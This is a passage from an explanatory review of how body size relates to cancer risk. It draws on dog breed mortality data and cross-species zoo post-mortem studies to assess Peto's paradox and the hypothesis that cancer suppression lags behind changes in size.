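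*Morbidity and mortality in elderly dogs* covers only old animals. Malignant tumours killed 45 of its 81 dogs over 20 kg (56%) and 42 of its 109 lighter dogs (39%). Among dogs that reach old age, large ones therefore die of cancer more often than small ones.

Large breeds also get cancer earlier. AVMA's *Study uses dog breed, weight, and sex to determine age* describes 3,452 dogs with cancer, whose median age at diagnosis ranged from 5 years in mastiffs to 11.5 in bichon frises. Much of this gap is due to lifespan, since a breed that rarely reaches 10 can't have many cancers at 11. If a cancer needs four driver mutations, half of the cancers that appear by age T should appear by 0.84T. With lifespan as T, that is about 6.0 years for a 77 kg mastiff and 10.8 for a 6 kg dog, so the mastiffs' cancers came only about a year earlier than the formula implies.

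### Whether cancer is why large dogs die young

Nunney's formula takes the short lives of large dogs as given, but cancer may be one reason for them. Da Silva and Cross (2023), in *Dog lifespans and the evolution of ageing*, allowed for the relatedness of breeds and found that larger ones have higher death rates throughout adult life, with cancer as the main cause. They favour the disposable soma theory, in which a body that puts most of its resources into growth and reproduction has less left for repairing cells and preventing cancer (University of Adelaide, *Why don’t larger dogs live as long as smaller breeds?*, 2023).

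If that were true of large dogs, they would have even more cancer at a given age than expected from their extra cells. The Dog Aging Project found less cancer than that, although its survey probably missed many fatal cancers.

Cancer also can't account for most of the difference in lifespan. Kraus reports that Finnish dogs that died of cancer lived 2.4 years less, on average, than dogs that died of old age. Even if cancer killed a third of a breed, it would shorten the breed's average life by only about 0.8 years, compared with a predicted gap of 4.5 years between the largest and smallest breeds. Among dogs that died of old age, large dogs also died younger than small ones, which suggests that they age faster in general. And if cancer were why giant dogs die sooner than Labradors, it should cause a larger share of giant dogs' deaths, but it causes a smaller share.

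Fleming and colleagues found that larger breeds died more often of musculoskeletal and gastrointestinal problems as well as cancer, although Da Silva later described cancer as the only studied cause of death whose rate rises with breed weight. Fleming's study classified each death by organ as well as by disease, so bone tumours may account for part of the musculoskeletal excess, but they can't account for the gastrointestinal excess.

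### Breeds with unusually high or low cancer

Four of the 85 breeds had clearly more cancer than the formula predicts, each more than 50% above its expected share: the flat-coated retriever, Scottish terrier, Bernese mountain dog and bullmastiff. Chance alone would put about two breeds that far above the curve, and only the flat-coated retriever was an outlier by Nunney's stricter test. But in most of the four, cancer was high in more than one country, which is unlikely by chance.

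Particular cancers account for much of the excess. Flat-coated retrievers often get histiocytic sarcoma, a cancer of immune cells. In the 2014 British survey, owners attributed 19.6% of the breed's deaths to unspecified cancer, compared with 8.7% for all dogs. Bernese mountain dogs are prone to related diseases, and cancer caused 55% of their deaths in the American records, compared with the formula's prediction of about a third. Scottish terriers get bladder cancer about 20 times as often as mixed-breed dogs.

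The risk of a single type of cancer varies much more between breeds than the risk of cancer as a whole. *Epidemiology of Four Major Canine Tumours in the UK*, which uses a registry of over a million tumour records, reports odds ratios of up to 50 for melanoma in some breeds and up to 28 for haemangiosarcoma, a cancer of blood vessels. Even the heaviest breeds have only a few times as many cells as an average dog, so inherited susceptibility must explain most of these differences.

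Terriers are the only group with consistently more cancer than the curve predicts. Cancer's share of deaths was above the curve in all ten terrier breeds with records from at least two countries, by an average of 55%, or eight percentage points. Longer lives could explain this only if terriers lived about 12%, or a year and a half, longer than their weight predicts, which seems unlikely. West Highland terriers had the longest median lifespan of the 25 breeds that Lewis and colleagues examined, but their 12.7 years is what the formula predicts for a dog of about 8 kg. Nunney suggests that inbreeding or selection when the group first formed left terriers with a shared susceptibility.

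Pointers and setters had about 16% less cancer than their size predicts, though less consistently, and bulldogs and Dalmatians also had less than predicted. None of the breeds had significantly less. Nunney takes this as a sign that breeding for size has not changed cancer suppression. Da Silva later tested this idea by comparing ancient and modern breeds.

Mammary tumours are an exception to the pattern, as Nunney cites a study of the Swiss registry in which they were more common in small breeds than in large ones. Small dogs' longer lives aren't enough to explain this. Under the formula, the longer life of a 5 kg dog multiplies its risk by 2.3 compared with a 35 kg dog, but its smaller number of cells divides the risk by seven. Something other than size must therefore strongly affect these tumours. Hormones and neutering are obvious candidates, since owners may neuter small and large dogs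 at different rates or ages.

### Osteosarcoma

Osteosarcoma is a bone cancer that mostly affects large dogs. In a review that Nunney cites, the five breeds with the highest incidence are the Great Dane, Saint Bernard, Irish wolfhound, greyhound and Rottweiler, all with odds ratios above 10. These breeds belong to four separate families, so a single defect inherited from a common ancestor is unlikely to explain their high incidence. The cause is probably related to their large size.

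Total cell number doesn't seem to be enough to explain the difference in risk. A 60 kg Great Dane has about three times as many cells as a 20 kg dog, which would roughly triple its risk at a given age, and its shorter life would reduce the difference over a lifetime. The greyhound is even harder to explain by cell number, because it weighs about as much as a Labrador, which isn't among the five breeds. The greyhound has longer legs and a lighter build than the Labrador.

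Nunney suggests that selection for large size prolonged the period of bone growth. Da Silva and Cross found that breeds became larger or smaller than wolves through changes in early growth rate, which suggests that large breeds also grow faster. Longer or faster growth could make bone cells divide more often in puppies and acquire driver mutations early.

As with human height, though, growing a bigger body takes few extra rounds of cell division, only about 3.8 more for a 70 kg dog than for a 5 kg dog. To raise the risk tenfold, growth signals would probably also have to speed up the turnover of cells near the ends of the long bones or have some other lasting effect.

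The ages of the affected dogs don't settle whether rapid growth raises the risk. Vets diagnose 80% of cases in Scottish deerhounds after the age of seven, and British dogs that died of bone tumours did so at a median age of 9.2 years, long after they had stopped growing. If rapid growth matters, it probably supplies some of the driver mutations, with the others following over several years. Rapid growth is the more plausible explanation, but nobody seems to have shown it directly. Researchers could test it by comparing breeds that reach similar adult weights at different speeds.

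Osteosarcoma also affects the estimate of M. It causes 15% to 20% of deerhound deaths, about half the total cancer share that the formula gives for a 40 kg dog. Without osteosarcoma, the cancer share would peak at a lower weight and fall faster among big breeds. The best-fitting number of driver mutations for the remaining cancers would probably be higher.

### Inbreeding

Breeders created many modern breeds from small numbers of dogs, and inbreeding can make harmful gene variants common by chance. If large breeds were more inbred, that could produce a false link between size and cancer. Inbreeding could also explain some of the scatter around the curve.

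Nunney compared each breed's excess or deficit of cancer with several genetic measures of inbreeding and found no significant link. In the American, British and Finnish data, 11 of the 12 correlations with overall inbreeding were slightly negative, so more inbred breeds had, if anything, a lower cancer share. The four breeds with the most excess cancer were only moderately more inbred than average. Kraus and colleagues also found no significant effect of genetic diversity on the cancer share in Finland.

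Inbreeding shortens dogs' lives. By three of Nunney's measures, breeds that were more inbred died younger than their weight predicts, and inbreeding accounted for about 8% of the variation. In Finland, the most genetically diverse breeds had a predicted lifespan 1.7 years longer than the least diverse.

Inbreeding could raise the risk of cancer without raising the share of deaths from cancer, because more inbred breeds die younger. If cancer requires four driver mutations, a breed that lives 10 years instead of 11 should have about a third less cancer. If the same share of its dogs still die of cancer, their risk at each age must be almost 50% higher.

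The Dog Aging Project avoids this problem by adjusting for age. It found malignant tumours about as common in mixed-breed dogs as in purebred ones (ratio 0.93, uncertainty range 0.82 to 1.07). Inbreeding is therefore unlikely to have a large effect on cancer overall, but it could still affect particular cancers. Kraus mentions evidence linking inbreeding to lymphoma among golden retrievers and to mammary cancer.

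### Metabolic rate

Nunney also used the dog data to test the rival explanation for Peto's paradox, that large animals get little extra cancer because their metabolism is slower. Dogs suit this test because breeds vary widely in size.

Across breeds, metabolic rate per kilogram falls with weight to the power 0.16. Suppose that the rate at which cells collect driver mutations falls in the same way. With four driver mutations, the risk is multiplied by weight to the power −0.64, and the formula becomes:

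p ∝ W^0.36 × T^4

The cancer share would then peak at about 14 kg, and a 35 kg dog would have a 12% lower share than a 5 kg dog. In the records, the 35 kg dog's share is about three times that of the 5 kg dog. Nunney found no sign that the slower metabolism of large breeds reduces their cancer, and concluded that the dog data do not support the metabolic explanation.

The test is less conclusive about a weaker metabolic effect because it assumes a known number of driver mutations. With the same metabolic slowdown, the cancer share would peak at 42 kg if cancers needed two driver mutations and at 25 kg if they needed three. A mixture of two-mutation and three-mutation cancers could produce the observed peak near 33 kg. A metabolic effect could therefore exist if dog cancers need fewer driver mutations than Nunney estimates, but it would have to be too weak to cancel the effect of size.

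## Comparisons across species

Within a species, cancer rises nearly in proportion to body size. Women who are 10 cm taller have about 13% more lean tissue and get about 12% more cancer. Dogs weighing 30 to 40 kg are about six times as heavy as dogs of the same age weighing under 10 kg, and have 3.7 times as many malignant tumours. The rise is far smaller between species. The clearest estimate so far is that a bird or mammal species 1,000 times heavier than another gets about 2.4 times as much cancer, and some studies find no rise.

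These results are easier to compare if we treat cancer risk as proportional to body mass to the power b. If b is 1, doubling the mass doubles the risk, as the multistage model predicts when cancer suppression stays the same. If b is 0, size makes no difference. The averages that Nunney used for human height give a b of about 0.9 for women and 0.8 for men, and the dog data give 0.74.

### Post-mortems from zoos

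Most of the evidence on other species comes from zoos, because vets there examine most of the animals that die. The early surveys found no link between size and cancer. Lynch writes that in 2015 Abegglen and colleagues reviewed 832 post-mortem reports from 36 mammal species and found that neither body size nor lifespan was correlated with cancer deaths.

In *Cancer risk across mammals* (2021), Vincze, Colchero and colleagues used records of 110,148 adult zoo mammals from 191 species, with post-mortem findings for 11,840 of them. They counted a cancer only if the vet thought it had contributed to the animal's death. Among species with at least one such death, the share of deaths due to cancer fell by about 2.8% for each doubling of body mass, from 3.8% at 1 kg to 2.9% at 1,024 kg. The fall wasn't statistically significant, and body mass accounted for less than 1% of the variation between species.

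The same study found that the cancer share rose by about 25% for each doubling of adult life expectancy, which wasn't significant either. The multistage model with four driver mutations predicts a 16-fold rise, so the observed effect of lifespan is even further from the prediction than the effect of size.

Size also matters much less than other differences between species. Cancer contributed to 57% of deaths in the kowari, a small marsupial, but to no deaths among 196 blackbuck, a kind of antelope. Mammals that eat other mammals had the most cancer, and even-toed hoofed animals such as antelopes had the least. Many of those hoofed animals are large, so differences between groups can easily hide an effect of size or be mistaken for one.

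Compton, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates*, analysed 16,049 post-mortems from 292 species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians. The share of animals with any tumour, benign or malignant, rose by 2.1 percentage points for each tenfold increase in body mass. The share with a malignant tumour rose by 0.65 points, which was not statistically significant. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in mass would add only about two points, compared with an average across species of 5.9%.

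The final version, *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025), reports more malignant tumours in heavier species only after adjusting for the length of pregnancy or incubation. Species with long gestations had less cancer, and large species tend to have long gestations, so the two effects partly cancel. But a long gestation may be part of how large species avoid cancer. Compton and colleagues suggest that species with unusually long gestations put more resources into controlling cell division. If so, adjusting for gestation removes some of the cancer suppression the comparison is meant to detect, and the unadjusted figure is the better guide to how much cancer large species get.

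Zoo animals often outlive wild ones, which could inflate their cancer rates. However, most of the animals with tumours died before reaching the average lifespan of their species. AACR's *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrate Species Decreases With Gestation Time* mentions other weaknesses. The records don't cover exposure to cancer-causing viruses or other environmental hazards, and a post-mortem can miss blood cancers.

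### How small samples blur the trend

These surveys typically include only 30 or 40 post-mortems per species. If vets examine 20 animals and find no cancer, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. Dujon and colleagues therefore reanalysed the published data with a Bayesian method that accounts for the uncertainty in each species' rate.

In the data from Compton and colleagues, there was a weak rise in malignant tumours with body size among mammals and amphibians, and no clear trend in birds. In the data from Vincze and colleagues, cancer deaths fell slightly as size increased.

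Dujon and colleagues then tested how much these trends depended on which species happened to have many post-mortems. They kept each species' observed cancer rate but shuffled the numbers of post-mortems among the species, 50 times for each dataset. The rise in mammals was significant in 42 of the 50 runs. For birds, it was significant in 8 runs with one dataset and 12 with another. The fall in cancer deaths among mammals was significant in 45 runs by one measure of mortality and 30 by another. Chance differences in how many post-mortems each species had could therefore have produced some of these trends or hidden others.

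Tumours can become more common with body size even as cancer deaths become less common. A tumour may have to grow larger to kill a large animal, and the animal could die of something else first. Zoos may also give their large animals better care. The multistage model predicts how often cancer starts, and either effect would make deaths a poor measure of that. But Dujon and colleagues consider the data too uncertain to settle whether size affects cancer risk across species.

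### Modelling counts of tumours

In *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) reported a clearer rise. They used Compton and colleagues' tumour records for the 263 species that also had suitable body-size data: 90 mammals, 79 birds, 63 lizards and snakes, and 31 amphibians.

Most earlier studies calculated the proportion of animals with cancer in each species and then compared it with body size. A proportion doesn't show how many animals were examined, since one case in 20 animals and ten in 200 both give 5%. Researchers can give more weight to species with more post-mortems, but the standard methods also assume that the data follow a bell curve. Cancer rates don't, because they can't fall below zero and many species have no recorded cases.

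Butler and colleagues instead modelled the number of tumours directly, with a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts. In simplified form:

log(expected tumours) = class + a × log(post-mortems) + b × log(body mass) + ancestry

The class term accounts for mammals having more cancer than birds of the same size. The ancestry term accounts for the resemblance between related species. As Lynch explains, if four species inherited a low cancer rate from one ancestor, they count as one observation rather than four.

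For malignant tumours in birds and mammals, b was 0.126, with a 95% interval from 0.029 to 0.221. The researchers first estimated separate slopes for the two classes, found no significant difference, and then fitted a single slope to both. Pooling the classes makes the estimate more precise, but failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. Dujon and colleagues, who also modelled counts but analysed the classes separately, found no clear trend in birds.

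The single slope was also estimated without five species whose tumour counts fitted the model badly. Four of them (the ferret, brown rat, hedgehog and budgerigar) are small for their class and prone to tumours, so dropping them probably made the slope steeper. Butler and colleagues report broadly similar results with them included.

Neither lifespan nor age at death significantly predicted cancer in the smaller groups of species with such data. The model's fixed predictors explained about 45% of the variation among birds and mammals, but not all of that can be attributed to size, because one of the predictors was the number of post-mortems, and examining more animals turns up more tumours.

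### What a slope of 0.126 means

The size of the effect depends on which logarithm the researchers used. Butler and colleagues took the natural logarithm of body mass, and a Poisson model normally predicts the natural logarithm of the count. The slope is therefore the power b, and it is the same whether mass is measured in grams or kilograms.

For a thousandfold difference in mass, the ratio of cancer rates is 1,000^0.126, or about 2.4. The ends of the interval give 1.2 and 4.6. With equal cancer suppression, the ratio would be 1,000. (Had the researchers used logarithms to base 10 for mass, the same slope would have meant a rise of only about 1.5-fold.)

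Simons provides a check on this reading. On a graph in the supplement to Butler and colleagues' study, cancer rises from about 2.5% to 7% as body mass increases by eight natural-log units, or roughly 3,000-fold. This 2.8-fold rise in cancer is close to the 2.7-fold rise calculated from the slope.

For amphibians, lizards and snakes, the researchers measured size as length from snout to vent because data on mass were scarce. The slope was 0.403. If mass grows with the cube of length, this is equivalent to a b of 0.13 for mass, almost the same as in birds and mammals.

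| Comparison | b | Cancer at twice the mass | Cancer at 1,000 times the mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with equal suppression | 1 | 2.0 times | 1,000 times |
| Women of different heights | 0.9 | 1.9 times | – |
| Men of different heights | 0.8 | 1.8 times | – |
| Dogs up to 40 kg, at the same age | 0.74 | 1.7 times | – |
| Birds and mammals, malignant tumours (Butler and colleagues) | 0.126 | 1.09 times | 2.4 times |
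| Amphibians, lizards and snakes, malignant tumours (Butler and colleagues) | 0.13 | 1.10 times | 2.5 times |
| Mammals, cancer deaths (Vincze and colleagues) | −0.04 | 0.97 times | 0.75 times |

The human figures are based on lean tissue and the others on body weight or a proxy for it, so small differences between rows mean little. The figures for people and dogs also compare individuals of the same age, whereas the species figures cover whole lives. Larger species usually live longer, which makes the predicted rise in cancer risk with size even steeper.

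A 2.4-fold rise across a thousandfold difference in mass implies that each kilogram of the larger animal is about 420 times less likely to produce a cancer. If a cancer requires four driver mutations, each mutation would have to be only about 4.5 times less likely over a lifetime, since 4.5^4 is about 410.

The records have many faults, but none could plausibly hide a thousandfold rise. Even if zoo vets missed half the cancers in the largest animals and none in the smallest, the true ratio would be about 5 rather than 2.4. It is much less certain that the slope is above zero, because a moderate bias or a different choice of species could remove such a small rise.

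### Whether the result refutes Peto's paradox

Butler and colleagues treated Peto's paradox as the claim that body size and cancer are unrelated across species. They found that cancer increased with body size and concluded that the paradox is false. In *Paradoxical indeed*, Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) replied that Peto claimed only that people don't get vastly more cancer than mice, not that cancer is unrelated to size. They added that earlier studies had already reported modest increases in cancer with size.

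They are right about what Peto claimed, and a 2.4-fold rise supports that claim. Butler and colleagues themselves write that large species have avoided the cancer burden expected from their size. Lynch calls the paradox false in a strict sense but true in a more relaxed one, in which large species get less cancer than expected. Only the relaxed version is the puzzle Peto raised.

Science Media Centre Spain collected similar reactions. Lisa Abegglen, who led the 2015 survey, said the study reports evidence of the paradox despite its title. Frédéric Thomas, who co-wrote the Bayesian reanalysis, said the study's message depends on debatable statistical choices.

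The data support few conclusions about individual species, as the findings on elephants show. Butler and colleagues found that Asian elephants had less cancer than expected, but the difference was not exceptional. Compton and colleagues cite two estimates of the share of Asian elephants with malignant tumours, 0.4% and 14.6%. The first would make elephants remarkably resistant to cancer, while the second is above the average for mammals.

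Butler and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct reply to this letter or to a second one in 2026. Their later papers restate that cancer risk rises with body size and focus on another finding, about how quickly species changed size.

### Species that changed size quickly

Butler and colleagues asked whether lineages that changed size a lot had evolved better defences against cancer. They used evolutionary trees of living species in which other researchers had scaled the length of each branch by how fast body size changed along it. They call the total branch length from the root of the tree to a species its pathwise rate. A high rate means the species' ancestors changed size faster than usual.

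Among birds and mammals of the same present size, those with a higher pathwise rate had fewer malignant tumours. The slope was −0.811 (interval −1.463 to −0.213), so a doubling of the pathwise rate went with about 43% fewer malignant tumours (range 14% to 64%). There was no significant link in amphibians and reptiles.

The researchers suggest that lineages whose body size changed quickly evolved stronger cancer suppression. They estimate that rapid change in size was associated with 56% less cancer in the Asian elephant, but only 12% less in a fruit bat 30,000 times lighter.

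Even if this is correct, it explains only a small part of the paradox. With the pathwise rate in the model, the slope for body mass rises from 0.126 to 0.158. A thousandfold increase in mass then multiplies cancer by 3.0 rather than 2.4, which is still far below 1,000. Most of the suppression in large species must have evolved in ways that the pathwise rate doesn't capture.

In the follow-up *Divergent evolutionary dynamics of benign and malignant tumors*, Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) found a similar slope of −0.944 for malignant tumours and no clear link for benign ones. They argue that selection acts mainly on the tumours that kill. The results fit the evolutionary explanation, but the uncertainty ranges for the two kinds of tumour overlap. The tumour data also come from the same collection as before, so the follow-up isn't independent confirmation.

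Compton, Boddy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these data in *Divergent understandings in comparative oncology*. Using their own method, which is based on proportions, they found no link between the pathwise rate and malignant tumours in birds or mammals. They also call the count model deeply flawed, saying that it adds or subtracts a fixed number of cancers regardless of how many animals the vets examined. This seems to be a misreading, because the effects in a Poisson model of this kind multiply, so a species with more post-mortems gets a proportionally larger adjustment.

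Their failure to find the link still matters, because a strong effect should still appear after a reasonable change of method. But the test may have been weak. It analysed birds and mammals separately, which left fewer species in each analysis, and it's unclear from the letter whether body size was held constant. Larger species tend to have both higher pathwise rates and somewhat more cancer, so leaving size out could hide a protective effect of fast change.

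In *Indirect genomic effects shape cancer risk across species*, Butler, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) compared about 14,000 genes in 109 species of birds and mammals. Faster protein evolution was associated with fewer tumours in 2,666 genes and with more tumours in 540. The researchers take this as a sign of widespread selection against cancer. However, most of the protective genes seemed to act at least partly through body size. If larger size raises cancer risk, a gene can lower that risk through size only by evolving faster in lineages with smaller bodies. That part of the pattern does little to explain how large animals acquired better defences.

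### What the rate of change can show about lag

If a lineage's body size increases faster than its defences against cancer improve, its members should have more cancer than expected for their size until they catch up. Compton and colleagues raised this possibility in both letters, and da Silva later tested it in dog breeds. The finding that fast-changing species have less cancer seems at first to count against such a lag.

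However, the pathwise rate ignores the direction of change, as Butler and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that one species grew from 1 kg to 10 kg while another shrank from 100 kg to 10 kg over the same period. Both changed tenfold and could have the same pathwise rate. If defences lag behind size, the first species should have more cancer than expected, and the second should have less because it would still have the defences of its larger ancestors. If enough lineages shrank, lag alone could therefore produce the negative slope.

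Erten, Tollis and Kokko (2025), in *Shrinking to bird size with dinosaur-level cancer defences*, modelled how cancer defences evolved as the dinosaur ancestors of birds shrank from about 220 kg to under 1 kg over 77 million years. The model assumed that strong defences reduce reproduction, so a smaller animal gains by losing some of them. With realistic mutation rates, the defences decayed. If suitable mutations were very rare, for example because most mutations that weaken defences also had harmful side effects, birds could have kept much stronger defences than they needed. Defences could therefore in principle lag behind body size for very long periods, but the model doesn't show that this happened.

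Butler and colleagues found that larger species had higher pathwise rates on average, which suggests that much of the change was an increase in body size. This only partly answers the objection, because their result compares species of the same present size, and among those a high rate could come from either increases or decreases in size.

The pathwise rate also does not indicate when the change happened. A lineage that grew quickly 50 million years ago can have the same value as one that did so in the last million years, though the first has had ample time to evolve better cancer suppression and only the second could still be catching up. The finding is therefore some evidence against a lag lasting tens of millions of years in most growing lineages. It can't rule out a lag of thousands or hundreds of thousands of years, which would barely affect a total that covers a lineage's whole history.

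A better test would estimate the body sizes of each species' ancestors and separate lineages that recently became larger from those that became smaller. If cancer suppression lags behind changes in body size, then among species of the same present size, those from lineages that became larger should have more cancer and those from lineages that became smaller should have less. If rapid increases in body size brought better suppression, the lineages that became larger would have less cancer. Compton and colleagues make the first prediction but have not tested it, and they say that detecting such subtle effects would require data on many more species.

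## Whether suppression has had time to evolve

Tall people would get more cancer than short people even if the average height of their population had not changed for a million years. Both groups share a gene pool and so have the same cancer suppression on average, but tall people have more cells.

Lag is a separate explanation that applies to whole populations. Suppose a population averaged 165 cm for a very long time and then grew to 175 cm within a few generations. Its cancer suppression would still match the smaller bodies, so it would have more cancer than a population that had always averaged 175 cm. But the hazard ratio per 10 cm would be about the same in both, so the rise in cancer with height among people alive today is not evidence of lag. Testing for lag would require comparing populations with the same average body size but different histories of body size.

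### How the idea arose

The idea that suppression may not have had time to evolve came from large dogs. Leroi, Koufopanou and Burt (2003), in *Cancer selection*, cited large dogs' high rate of osteosarcoma as evidence that larger size brings more cancer. Caulin and Maley (2011), in *Peto's Paradox: evolution's prescription for cancer prevention*, put that rate at 200 times the rate in small and medium-sized breeds. They wrote that large dogs had probably not had enough time to evolve extra protection against cancer in response to such extreme selection for size.

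In *The real war on cancer*, Nunney considered whether large breeds might already have evolved cancer defences to match their size, since dogs that die of cancer early don't breed. On balance, Nunney agreed with Caulin and Maley that there had been too little time for this, though neither work tested it. Nunney also doubted that osteosarcoma was a good example, because it may result from the long growth period of large breeds.

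The argument also applies to small breeds. Nunney took the ancestral weight of dogs to be about 35 kg, so a 5 kg breed should have inherited more suppression than it needs. Its lifetime cancer risk should be 0.26 times that of a 35 kg dog if cancers require three driver mutations, or 0.40 times if they require five, even though it lives about 2.5 years longer. In a wild species that evolved a smaller body, selection would remove the extra suppression if it reduced fitness, or harmful mutations would slowly erode it. Nunney thought small breeds were too recent for either to have happened.

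The low share of deaths from cancer in small breeds fits this prediction. If every breed's suppression had adjusted to its size, that share would not rise about threefold between 5 and 35 kg. Suppression therefore seems to have changed little as breeds diverged in size. But the death records don't show whether it needed more time to evolve or whether there was no selection for it to change.

### Which sizes are new

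The hypothesis holds only if large breeds are larger than the ancestors in which their cancer suppression evolved. Plassais, vonHoldt and colleagues (2022) describe some of the history of body size in dogs in *Natural and human-driven selection of a single non-coding body size variant*. They compared 1,431 genomes from 13 species of the dog family and identified a variant that seems to affect the gene for IGF-I. One form of the variant is associated with small size and another with large size.

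The small form is older, and is also carried by coyotes, jackals, foxes, cats and ferrets. The large form appeared in wolves more than 53,000 years ago and became the more common form in them. Dogs have had both forms for at least 9,500 years. An earlier study, *The IGF1 small dog haplotype is derived from Middle Eastern grey wolves*, used different genetic markers and dated the mutation for small size to after domestication, but also concluded that small dogs appeared early.

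Northern wolves weigh about 40 kg, and the first dogs were probably large and wolf-like, so a Labrador or a flat-coated retriever is no heavier than its distant ancestors. This is a problem for the adaptive lag hypothesis, because the breeds with the highest cancer shares mostly weigh between 29 and 42 kg, and a recent increase beyond wolf size can't explain their cancer. Protection from other causes of death may explain more of it. Da Silva points out in the University of Adelaide summary that pet dogs face fewer accidents and infections than wild animals do. More of them therefore reach the ages at which cancer is common.

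Lag could still apply to these breeds if their more recent ancestors were smaller than wolves. Plassais and colleagues estimate that a Siberian sled dog from 9,500 years ago weighed 24.8 kg, and that three dogs from Israel weighed about 14.6 kg about 2,300 years ago. If dogs lost some of their cancer suppression over thousands of years at such weights, a 35 kg breed developed from them would have too little for its size. Nobody seems to have shown that this loss happened. Giant breeds are the clearest candidates for lag because they are much heavier than wolves.

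Small dogs could start to lose surplus suppression only when breeders closed each breed to outsiders, which for most European breeds was within the last 200 years. Before that, small and large dogs interbred and shared a gene pool, as short and tall people do, so most of the 9,500-year history of small dogs doesn't count. The IGF-I variant also gives an incomplete history of size, because the gene accounts for only about 15% of the variation in size between breeds. Plassais and colleagues attribute the most dramatic changes to breeding in the last two centuries.

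### Ancient and modern breeds

Da Silva compared ancient and modern breeds to test whether cancer suppression has lagged behind changes in body size. Ancient breeds should have had more time to evolve suppression suited to their size, so they should have less cancer and longer lives than modern breeds of the same weight. They should also have smaller litters if suppression takes resources away from reproduction.

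Da Silva classified breeds by their share of modern European ancestry, averaged over ten dogs per breed. Seven breeds had less than 20% and were classed as ancient, with histories of more than 500 years. The 104 breeds with at least 90% were classed as modern, established within about the last 200 years. A higher limit for the ancient group would have included some recent breeds, such as the eurasier.

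Ancient breeds lived 1.29 years longer than modern breeds of the same weight (95% confidence interval roughly 0.7 to 1.9 years). In both groups, each extra 10 kg shortened life by about 0.87 years. Ancient breeds also had smaller litters. At 10 kg, the predicted litter was 4.3 puppies in ancient breeds and 5.1 in modern ones. At 50 kg, it was 6.9 in ancient breeds and 7.9 in modern ones.

Cancer data existed for only three ancient breeds: the basenji, the chow chow and the Tibetan mastiff. As body weight increased from 10 to 50 kg, the cancer share rose by about 70% among modern breeds but fell by about two-thirds along the line through the three ancient breeds. The difference between the slopes was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but da Silva considers the data too sparse for a firm conclusion.

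That caution is right, because the downward slope depends heavily on one breed, the Tibetan mastiff, which weighs about 49 kg while the other two weigh 26 and 10 kg. Nunney reports that the Finnish data on its causes of death cover only 72 dogs and that no other country's data confirm its apparently low cancer share. If 10% of those dogs had died of cancer, that would be about seven dogs, but with the same true risk the number could easily have been three or 13 by chance.

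Better data could still support da Silva. Ancient breeds live longer, which should give them more time to get cancer. If cancer requires four driver mutations and suppression is equal, a breed that lives 12.3 years instead of 11 should have a cancer share about 56% higher. Equal cancer shares in ancient and modern breeds of the same weight would therefore suggest that the ancient breeds were better protected at each age.

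Lifespan alone is much weaker evidence, because lower cancer rates can't explain the whole gap. According to the Finnish figures, a breed in which a third of dogs die of cancer would live only about 0.8 years longer without cancer. Even if ancient breeds never got cancer, most or all of the remaining half-year would need another cause.

Da Silva also found that neither lifespan nor litter size helped to predict a breed's cancer share after accounting for weight. If suppression lengthened life and reduced litter size, breeds with little cancer for their weight should tend to live longer and have smaller litters, although noisy records could hide a modest link.

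Inbreeding is another possible cause of the gap. Da Silva argues that no evidence shows that less inbreeding explains the ancient breeds' advantage, and that less inbreeding would make their litters larger rather than smaller. The point about litters is good, but the Finnish records link genetic diversity to longer life, and da Silva's model didn't include a measure of inbreeding. Breeds could live longer because they are less inbred and have smaller litters for an unrelated reason.

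### Lifespans from different sources

Lifespans for modern breeds were average ages at death from the Finnish kennel club database. Those for at least four of the ancient breeds came from kennel clubs, handbooks and pet companies, and were usually the midpoint of a published range. It is unclear which figures da Silva used for the other three, because Finnish data were available according to the methods section, but the appendix lists lifespans from the American Kennel Club.

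The table compares each breed's lifespan and litter size in the appendix with the values expected for its weight. The expected lifespan is 13.3 − 0.08W, where W is the breed's weight, from Nunney's line for the pooled American and British data. The expected litter size comes from da Silva's results for modern breeds.

| Ancient breed | Weight | Listed lifespan | Expected lifespan | Listed litter | Expected litter |
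|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basenji | 10 kg | 13.5 years | 12.5 years | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| New Guinea singing dog | 12 kg | 15 years | 12.4 years | 4 | 5.3 |
| Dingo | 14 kg | 15 years | 12.2 years | 5 | 5.6 |
| Jindo | 18 kg | 14.5 years | 11.8 years | 6 | 6.1 |
| Chow chow | 26 kg | 10 years | 11.2 years | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| Greenland sledge dog | 37 kg | 11 years | 10.3 years | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| Tibetan mastiff | 49 kg | 11 years | 9.4 years | 9 | 7.8 |

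On average, the seven breeds live about 1.5 years longer than expected, close to da Silva's figure. Most of this comes from the dingo, the New Guinea singing dog and the jindo, which each live more than 2.6 years longer than expected. The other four live an average of only half a year longer than expected.

The choice of source could create or remove a gap of this size. Nunney's pooled line averages an American line, 14.0 − 0.08W, and a British one, 12.6 − 0.08W, which differ by 1.4 years at every weight. On average, the basenji, chow chow, sledge dog and mastiff live about 0.2 years less than the American line predicts, mainly because of the chow chow. A fairer test would take the lifespans of ancient and modern breeds from the same source. The American Kennel Club publishes figures for many breeds, so this wouldn't require new data.

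Dingoes and New Guinea singing dogs also differ from the other breeds because they exist mainly as feral populations. Da Silva used data from captive animals to make them more comparable with pets. Still, their lifespans may reflect good care in captivity or past natural selection for general health, rather than better cancer suppression in particular.

The litter sizes don't fit a trade-off very well either. The chow chow has much smaller litters than expected, yet it is the only one of the seven breeds with a shorter listed lifespan than expected. The Tibetan mastiff has larger litters and a longer life than expected, but its litter size comes from a pet-care company's website and may be wrong.

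There is some experimental support for a trade-off between suppressing cancer and growing and reproducing. Da Silva cites mice with an overactive version of the tumour suppressor gene *TP53*, which had less cancer but grew less and were less fertile. Those mice also died younger, so the experiments do not support the idea that more suppression lengthens life.

### The assumed family tree

Related breeds, like related species, are not fully independent evidence. Da Silva used a method that accounts for this, but it requires a family tree with dates.

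Few modern breeds have known dates of origin, so Da Silva assumed that they all split from one ancestor 200 years ago, which makes them all equally related. The three ancient Asian breeds split from each other 500 years ago in Da Silva's evolutionary tree.

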